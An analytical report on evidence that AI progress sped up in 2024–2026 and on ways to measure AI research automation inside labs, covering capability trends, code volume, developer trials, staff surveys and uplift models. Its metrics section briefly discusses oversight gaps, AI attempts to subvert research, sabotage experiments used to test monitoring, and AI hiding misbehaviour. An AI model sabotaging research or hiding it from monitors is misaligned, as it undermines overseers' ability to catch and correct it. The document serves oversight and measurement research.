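### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on real data and found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before. Their alarm was set to trigger at a twofold speedup, so it would not have gone off. They published the result in December 2025, about 20 months after the break.

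Epoch AI repeated the exercise with 17 record-setting models from late 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected lines, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. When Epoch redrew the sample at random many times, the middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the middle 90% of break dates from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines scored better than one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The evidence for some acceleration was therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular size or date.

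Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped the requirement that the lines meet. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later models. One of the curves rises to infinity at a fixed date. On three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), the best description was one line for ordinary models and a separate one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a jump in capability and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. To check that more frequent releases were not being mistaken for faster progress, Epoch repeated the analysis on daily values interpolated between releases and reached the same conclusions.

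This result probably explains the odd date of April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Because the two lines have to meet, they can't represent a jump, so the second line has to start early to reach the higher scores in time.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a real change. But Epoch warns that the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than "AI progress has doubled" suggests.

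By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, a ratio of about 2.2. The trend line for reasoning models also started 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The slower trend depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023 and was not clearly beaten for a year. Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning models rise by about 11 points a year, and the ratio of the faster trend to the slower one falls from 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points in either direction. Leaving it out would be hard to justify, since the slow year was real, but much of the measured acceleration comes from comparing later progress with that year.

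Sceptics of a lasting acceleration have proposed that developers made a one-off gain by scaling up reinforcement learning and then returned to the old pace. One version, in the discussion of the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, is based on METR's 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly, and resume their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Epoch's index doesn't support this. Between o3 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its record score rose by 15.4 points in under fourteen months, or about 13 points a year, and a single jump can't explain a pace that lasted that long after it.

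### Was there a second acceleration in 2026?

The argument started again in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Outside estimates put it at about 161 on Epoch's scale, roughly on the existing trend. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version may contain more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. But the figure of 161 was converted from Anthropic's figures, so much of the disagreement must come from what Mythos was compared with. It was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, which had lagged behind the best in the field, but only level with the trend for the field as a whole.

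Todd thought that a fluke, catching up or an unusually large training run was more likely than a lasting change of pace, and proposed watching whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend. The next two models to set records in Epoch's data were above trend, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend line in April, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5, was half a point above it in June. No public model in the data had beaten Fable 5 by September, when the trend line had passed 165. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That is about six points above Epoch's September line, or five months of progress, although Epoch had changed its fitting method in between. Within a few months, someone could have used the same index to argue first that progress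 was slowing and then that it was accelerating.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of that reading and considers it untenable after including the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, as METR did when it estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration. Because companies use new models internally first, steady progress inside a company can look from outside like a plateau followed by a jump.

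## Measurements of how laboratories work

The most direct evidence of research automation is inside AI companies, in how they use their staff, money and computers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking this automation. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others whether people still understand and control the research.

### The fourteen metrics

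Five of the metrics come from experiments. Evaluators test models on research tasks, compare AI systems with people and with teams of both, and look for misbehaviour in research settings. They also measure how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed score. A company can also instruct a model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its systems and count how often its own monitoring catches the model.

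Two metrics come from surveys in which staff report how much AI helps them and researchers report how far AI shaped major decisions, such as whether to launch a training run. Three operational metrics measure how researchers divide their time, how much AI-generated work has defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The remaining four cover the organisation's headcount, its use of compute, the share of its spending that goes on compute, and the actions it lets AI systems take.

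The table covers the seven metrics that say most about daily work inside a company.

| What the company records | What a change could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | More time directing and checking AI: AI does more of the research | New company priorities |
| Compute by use | A larger share for internal AI agents: more automation | Weak customer demand, more efficient models |
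| Compute as a share of research spending | A rise: machines are doing work that people did | A larger training run, dearer chips |
| Number and seniority of researchers | A fall: AI is replacing people | Funding, the job market, a change of strategy |
| Actions AI systems may take without approval | A longer list: more automation and more need for oversight | More reliable AI, or a tidier record of existing practice |
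| Defects in AI-generated work and when they came to light | More defects found after review: oversight is falling behind | Better detection, a wider definition of a defect |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | More attempts: more need for oversight | Better monitoring, misunderstood instructions |

A company would record researchers' time by installing software that sorts their on-screen activity into categories. A fall in coding time is strong evidence of automation if the hours went to instructing AI systems and reading their output. The fall alone is weak evidence, because the hours could have gone to meetings. The software misses any thinking people do away from the computer, and it doesn't measure how tiring an hour of review is.

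Compute figures are most useful when they separate the AI a company runs for itself from the AI it runs for customers. If both double, the company may just have grown, but if internal use triples while customer use doubles, automation is a likelier explanation. The ratio of internal to customer use also rises when customers leave, so an observer needs the absolute amounts too.

Compute's share of spending is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts but can mislead. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on the rest of its research budget, so compute's share is 80%. If it adds a $5 billion training run, the share rises to 87%, although the same people are doing the same work. A breakdown of compute by use would show that the training run caused the increase.

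Headcount may even rise as AI automates more of the work, which would make it a misleading indicator. As long as some tasks still need people, AI makes each person more productive and therefore more worth hiring. A company could keep recruiting until shortly before AI took over the last of those tasks.

### The oversight gap

Automation can also weaken control over research without speeding it up. Chan and colleagues describe this danger as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as people understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. They distinguish actual oversight from the capacity for it. If a company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools skips reviews to save time, its capacity stays the same but the gap widens.

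AI agents produce more work for people to check, and they may make more mistakes than people do. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot those mistakes. But automation can also improve oversight, because it can free researchers to review more and agents leave detailed logs. A company can also watch its agents continuously, which its staff would be unlikely to accept for themselves.

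Suppose a team can review 100 changes to its code each week, and agents raise the number of changes from 100 to 400. If automated review handles 200 of them, 100 changes a week are still merged without any review. Someone who counted only the changes would think the team had become four times as productive and would miss the gap in review.

A company can measure the gap by tracking defects, provided it also records how closely someone reviewed each piece of work. If defects become more common among changes that received the same level of review, the work needs more oversight, whereas a rise only in the overall rate may mean that reviewers are checking less. In one analysis of this general kind, Anthropic found that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This is evidence about the company's capacity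 for oversight, but it doesn't show how many defects in AI-written code now get past review, and it leaves out bugs that never caused an incident.

A low count of subversion attempts could mean that AI systems behave well or that they hide their misbehaviour. The sabotage experiments help distinguish these possibilities, because the company knows how many attempts it ordered. If its monitoring catches 80% of those, four detected incidents in real work would suggest about five attempts. This estimate assumes that a model acting on its own is as easy to catch as one following an order in a test.

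Chan and colleagues recommend interpreting the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increase, that is more worrying than either change alone. A company could also respond directly to a gap in oversight, for instance by slowing its agents' work whenever the share of unreviewed changes to training code passed a limit. It could apply this rule without first determining whether AI progress had accelerated.

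### What code volume measures

Code output is much simpler to measure. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. It gave the same multiple for the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the baseline that includes 2025 should give a smaller multiple. The difference matters little for a rough figure, but a trigger set at "ten times the baseline" would have to specify the baseline period.

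The figure is still evidence of a change, because it stayed constant for four years and then rose eightfold, which is hard to explain without AI. Growth in staff can't explain the rise, since the figure is per engineer. Anthropic also says that it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes the most obvious motive for padding.

Code volume measures only how much code Anthropic accepted, and AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Some of the code is also for work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that its model Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Since nobody would have made them otherwise, the fixes made the service more reliable but did not save four years of research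 time. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, adds that eight times more code doesn't mean eight times more research, because researchers do more than write code.

Code volume can also level off while AI keeps improving. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If output stopped growing because reviewers couldn't keep up, outsiders might think AI had reached a limit. If the company then merged code without human review, output would jump and the oversight gap would widen.

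Epoch AI has tried measuring output in hours of work instead of lines of code, using the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the result without AI. Epoch added up these estimates for each contributor by day. On a small but growing fraction of days, one person's contributions amounted to more than 24 hours of unaided work. Long-winded code should not raise the total, and outsiders can use the method without the company's help. But a change that nobody needed counts as much as an important one, and the results depend on the AI models' estimates.

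In a similar exercise, METR (2026) analysed transcripts of its own staff's work with a coding agent in January 2026. It estimated that the agent sped up the assisted tasks by a factor ranging from about 1.5 to about 13 across seven people. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on uplift, which is how much more work people get done with AI than without it. Someone who finishes the assisted tasks ten times faster probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

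Anthropic also tracks how often its coding agent completes a task without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate measures useful work more closely than a count of lines of code does. But another Claude model grades each session, and the rate can change because staff give the agent different tasks.

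### Trials with and without AI

None of these figures show what the same people would have achieved without AI, which a controlled trial is designed to estimate. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Random assignment should make the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a consistent difference in completion time can be attributed to AI.

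Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They believed AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, so their estimates were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average. The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and developers working on projects they knew well, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect today. The developers' misjudgement remains the best reason to be wary of people's estimates of their own gains.

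In August 2025, METR (2026) started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

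METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

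A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial shows no saving.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The lower pay probably deterred some people from taking part too, so the refusals don't reliably measure how much developers had come to rely on AI.

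The data METR did collect give some support to its explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem able to predict, to some extent, where AI will help, so leaving out the most promising tasks would bias the result downwards. But 12% is far smaller than a tenfold saving, and the analysis can't measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

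METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable". One alternative is to assign developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. Participants would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people might join if they risked losing AI altogether. The trial would also need more participants to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter trials with better pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Its comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used a fixed task and gave everyone an AI model, so METR didn't have to persuade anyone to work without one.

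The original trial design, which compares work done with and without AI, becomes less accurate as AI becomes more useful, because more people refuse to work without it. It also becomes more expensive, because the work done without AI takes increasingly long by comparison. A government that relied on such trials would probably miss an acceleration.

### Asking people about their own work

A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without it, and their answers depend heavily on what they imagine. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (the gain in speed) and how much more useful their work had become (the gain in value). If a researcher used AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand, the gain in speed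 would be large, but the gain in value would be small if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

The median reported gain in speed was a factor of 3. The median reported gain in value was a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had designed two of its three phrasings to give about the same answer, but the answers differed. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial.

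Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical. An AI company could get a much higher response rate from its own researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR recommends that companies ask about value and direct the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the benefit more realistically than the people using the tools.

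### Anthropic's survey of February 2026

Even a poor estimate can be useful as one clue among several, but relying on a survey to decide that a model is below a threshold is riskier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to fully automating AI research. The company's tests could no longer settle the question. The model had saturated or nearly saturated most tasks in one internal set. It scored 0.613 on another, where Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.

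Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether, with better scaffolding and tools, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

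METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, the survey would still have produced a unanimous "no".

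Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to believe that the company had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on answers that imply higher risk can bias a survey, because nobody checks whether the reassuring answers also came from a misunderstanding.

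One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording. In fact, after the follow-up, fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards in Anthropic's policy, and its opening line told staff that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned about the coarse answers and people's poor record of judging AI's effect on their work. It also objected that ruling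 out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration, since AI could carry out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a whole field. A company can't get evidence from public use before it releases a model, so such evidence couldn't replace a better survey. METR recommended using a larger sample and neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "below 1%" or letting respondents give any percentage. It also suggested tracking spending on research inputs and gains in algorithmic efficiency, which Chan and colleagues had proposed in similar form.

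### Ranking the measures

The measures differ in how well they track research automation, what they cost, how much a company would mind disclosing them, and how early they change. The table ranks them by overall usefulness as early warnings of research automation. Lead time means the time before a general acceleration of AI progress.

| Rank | Measure | Validity | Cost | Commercial sensitivity | Likely lead time |
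|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers' time | Fairly high | Moderate | Low to moderate | Some |
| 2 | Compute for internal AI use | Fairly high | Low | High | Some |
| 3 | AI permission lists | Moderate | Low | Moderate to high | Possibly the longest |
| 4 | Defects and subversion incidents | High for oversight, low for speed | High | Moderate to high | Short |
| 5 | Staff surveys | Low to moderate | Low | Low | Some |
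| 6 | Controlled trials | High only if people comply | Very high | Low to moderate | Short |
| 7 | Code volume | Low | Very low | Low | Some |
| 8 | Compute's share of spending | Low on its own | Very low | Moderate | Uncertain |
| 9 | Headcount | Low | Low | Moderate to high | Little or none |

Researchers' time ranks first because it covers many of their activities, including some that no test measures, and doesn't depend on their opinion of AI. Compute for internal AI use is nearly as informative and easier to record, since companies already track it closely. It ranks lower because the figures reveal so much about a company's strategy that outsiders are unlikely to see them.

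Lists of what AI systems are permitted to do may change earliest, because a company that follows its own rules has to permit AI systems to launch large training runs before they launch any. These lists are less reliable if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Defects and incidents provide the best evidence about oversight, but a company has to build systems to find and label them, and many defects are discovered only long after the work is done.

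Trials are among the best measurements for isolating the effect of AI, but they are too slow and too easily biased for early warning. METR's second trial began in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they nearly triple in six months. Surveys take much less time, can cover any part of research, and can include questions about what people expect next. The trend in their answers may still be informative if people exaggerate by a similar amount each time, but nobody has shown that they do.

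Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators. Even a complete set could miss the most important change. For example, choosing research directions might take 3% of researchers' time and be the only work AI can't do. Automating it could speed up progress dramatically but would change the record of how researchers spend their time by only three percentage points.

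Companies also have reasons to keep the most useful measurements secret. When METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such data to governments confidentially. They also warn that companies could understate their automation to avoid regulation, and recommend that outside organisations collect some of the data, using the same methods at every company.

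## From faster research work to faster AI progress

Kwa notes that Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in output from AI, and that a month later the company described AI's effect on the pace of its AI progress as "well short" of a doubling. Both statements can be true, because researchers' output is only one input to AI progress. A company that has promised to act when the pace of progress doubles can't tell from its researchers' output alone whether that has happened. It also needs a model of how research work turns into better AI, and the answer depends heavily on which model it picks.

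### When coding is only half of the work

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, of which 20 go to coding and 20 to everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the project 22.5, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 20 hours would remain, and the speed-up could never exceed 2. In general, if coding takes up a share *s* of the time and becomes *k* times faster,

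$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

This limit assumes that every project needs as much coding as before. But when code is faster to write, researchers may use more of it to replace other work, for instance by running ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code, which is different from writing the same code eight times faster. If each project still needed a fixed amount of code, and half the work were something other than coding, faster coding could at most have doubled the total code. The eightfold rise therefore means that code has replaced other kinds of work, or that much of the new code did little for research.

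### What eight times as much code implies

In a July 2026 analysis, Kwa mostly treats the rise in code as a sign of real research gains. Kwa estimates what economists would call a serial uplift, the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up all their work to gain as much as they do from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests interpreting the staff survey the same way, as if each technical employee did four hours' work in every hour.

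The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how output depends on several inputs. In this function, more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, though with less and less effect. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M*, other work stays the same and coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

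With *M* at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other research work. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, as in the 40-hour project. At 1, the formula is Cobb-Douglas. Between 0.5 and 2, the estimated uplift moved only from 2.75 to 2.91. At 0.5, code is a poor replacement for other work, so researchers should have cut coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need coding to be 23 times faster. At 2, code is a good replacement, so they should be spending 83% of their time on it, and coding need only be 4.8 times faster. The two cases give similar totals partly by luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to the eightfold increase used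 here.

The share of time that went to coding before AI matters far more. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. The same formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%.

The code may also have become wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa also expects AI to help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Allowing for a moderate amount of wordiness as well lowers it to about 2. On the other hand, all these figures assume that AI helps only with coding. If it made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 for the effect of coding agents alone.

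Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output rose only about 2.5-fold, and the formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush was also less sure that the figure counts the right group of people.

Much of this disagreement is about whether researchers spend their time where it does the most good. Kwa's model assumes that they do, so if they write a lot of code, the code must be valuable. But people also write code because AI has made it fun, and Kwa lists this as one reason the true uplift could be below 2. Records of researchers' time would not show whether it was well spent, but they would help, because the model predicts very different shares of time spent coding depending on how well code replaces other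 work.

### From research work to AI progress

Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift does not by itself give the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for a doubled rate of progress, and a footnote illustrates doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples its training compute and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Its effective compute, the product of these two gains, then grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

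If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Algorithms must therefore improve at triple their old rate for overall progress to double. The multiple would be smaller if algorithms had supplied more of the baseline growth, for example 2.5 if they had supplied two thirds instead of half. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the requirement at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.

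Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and models them with a Cobb-Douglas function. If compute for experiments follows its previous trend, the pace of algorithmic progress then varies with the square root of research labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this rule to the example in Anthropic's footnote.

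| Research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Yearly growth of effective compute | Rate of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 9 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 14 times | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 27 times | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3 | 81 times | 2 |
| 16 times | 4 | 243 times | 2.5 |

Doubling researchers' output speeds up AI progress by only about a fifth. Even if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is accurate, it would speed up progress by only half.

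Kwa estimated that a doubling requires a much lower uplift, about 3.5. This is the uplift at which research itself would go twice as fast under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which research speed varies with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Kwa's estimate differs from Cotra's mainly because it doubles a different quantity. The exponents make little difference, since the same formula gives about 7.4 times the labour for tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, close to Cotra's nine. A policy that specifies only "twice the speed" could therefore apply at an uplift of 3.5 or 9.

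Kwa also warned that a doubling attributable to AI is a late signal. The 0.55 and 0.45 formula implies that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would be going about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached a factor of two.

The uplift needed to sustain a doubled rate of progress also grows over time. A company whose algorithms improve three times as fast uses up three years' worth of the easier ideas every year. Its human workforce keeps growing at about the old pace, so AI has to provide more and more of the labour to hold progress at the new rate. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic's uplift may need to be around 10 after several months of faster progress, though it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it is weak confirmation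 because people have a poor record of judging their own gains.

### Separating AI's part from the rest

Measuring an acceleration in AI progress doesn't show what caused it. Attribution means judging how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research and how much came from other factors. Anthropic's policy lists those factors as headcount, compute and general productivity.

An analyst can start with the inputs that are easiest to count and compare how fast each one grew before and after progress sped up. An input that kept growing at its old pace explains none of the acceleration, even if it explains much of the progress. For example, if training compute tripled every year before and after, it can't be why the pace of progress doubled.

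Suppose instead that a company's research staff had been growing by 50% a year and then doubles in one year. The company ends that year with a third more researchers than it would have had at the old rate. The square-root rule implies that algorithms improve about 15% faster, which speeds up overall progress by about 8% in Anthropic's example. The extra hiring explains some of the acceleration, but far less than a doubling in the pace of progress.

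Whatever remains may still have causes other than AI. A company may have found an unusually productive research direction, as the whole field did with reinforcement learning, or bought better data. Analysts therefore look for direct evidence that AI was doing more of the work when progress sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, after using internal scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews at Anthropic. Outsiders have little of this data, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supplies some, including how the company allocates compute and how much of its AI research is done by AI.

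Compute for experiments is the hardest input to account for, since a company may buy more of it because AI has made its researchers faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that counting compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If AI triples research labour and the company responds by tripling its research compute, Greenblatt's formula gives a threefold speedup in research, with 55% due to labour and 45% to compute on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

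Part of this dispute is about which question to ask. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without AI should credit AI with both effects, because the company would otherwise have had much less reason to buy the extra compute. A regulator who wants to know what a limit on research compute would achieve should count the compute separately. Tadepalli addresses the second question and concludes that the case for such limits is stronger than METR's figure suggests.

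The size of the effect depends on how much compute the company added. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that each additional unit costs the same, which is unlikely when the company must buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI would keep its full 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Anthropic's own records would be better evidence than any assumption about prices.

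More research compute might also explain why estimates of the uplift differ so much. Under the square-root rule, tripling both labour and research compute has the same effect as multiplying labour alone by nine. Kwa's July estimate of the uplift is close to three, and Cotra's November estimate is close to nine. But Kwa counted only coding and used code from the spring, and newer models may have raised the true figure considerably since then.

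Researchers cannot observe what a company such as Anthropic would have achieved without using AI in its research, because no comparable company trained the same models without it. Controlled trials measure AI's effect on single tasks, but not how much a company's progress depends on those tasks. Use of AI, research compute and reinforcement learning also all grew over the same period, so timing does little to separate their effects.

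The acceleration could still be harmful even if AI did not cause it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that if AI did not supply the extra research effort, and hiring and experiment compute did not grow much faster, the same effort must be producing more progress than before. That would make a future feedback loop stronger, because each gain in AI labour would lead to a larger gain in capability.

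### Whether compute limits the speed-up

Under the square-root rule, algorithms could improve at any speed given enough labour. Many AI researchers doubt this. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so plentiful thinking would not bring enormous speed-ups. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares the problem to the Manhattan Project, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb, because the plants would still have needed just as long to make the uranium and plutonium.

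The constraint is tighter when research labour is a poorer substitute for the compute used in experiments. The table shows the pace of algorithmic progress for three elasticities of substitution, assuming that labour and compute have equal weight and that compute follows its previous trend.

| Research labour | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
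| 9 times | 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 16 | 2 |

The three assumptions give nearly the same result at a twofold uplift but differ by a factor of five at a hundredfold uplift. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish them at twofold, so years of experience with modest uplifts have not settled the argument.

Anthropic's recent acceleration is a better test of the strong bottleneck view. The pace of its progress roughly doubled while its training compute kept growing at the old rate. On the strong bottleneck view, as Davidson describes it, faster growth in labour should make little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. With an elasticity of 0.5, algorithms could have improved at most twice as fast as before, and progress in the footnote's example would have been at most 1.5 times as fast.

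But researchers run most of their experiments on compute other than training compute. If Anthropic's research compute had risen to twice the level expected from its earlier trend, the ceiling would have doubled too. Six times the labour would then have been enough to triple the pace of algorithmic progress, even at an elasticity of 0.5. The test is therefore only as reliable as the data on research compute, and Tadepalli's objection depends on the same data. On 12 November Davidson wrote that the result ruled out strong bottleneck views. In a revised version six days later, Davidson claimed only that it "counts against the most extreme" one, which fits the evidence better.

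Davidson finds it more plausible that compute will become a limit later, once progress is several times as fast as today. Some algorithms may also help only in large training runs, in which case researchers could not find them with small experiments, however quickly they worked. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, which is weak evidence against both ideas. But METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A company that can keep buying research compute might also see no bottleneck for a year even if compute were essential.

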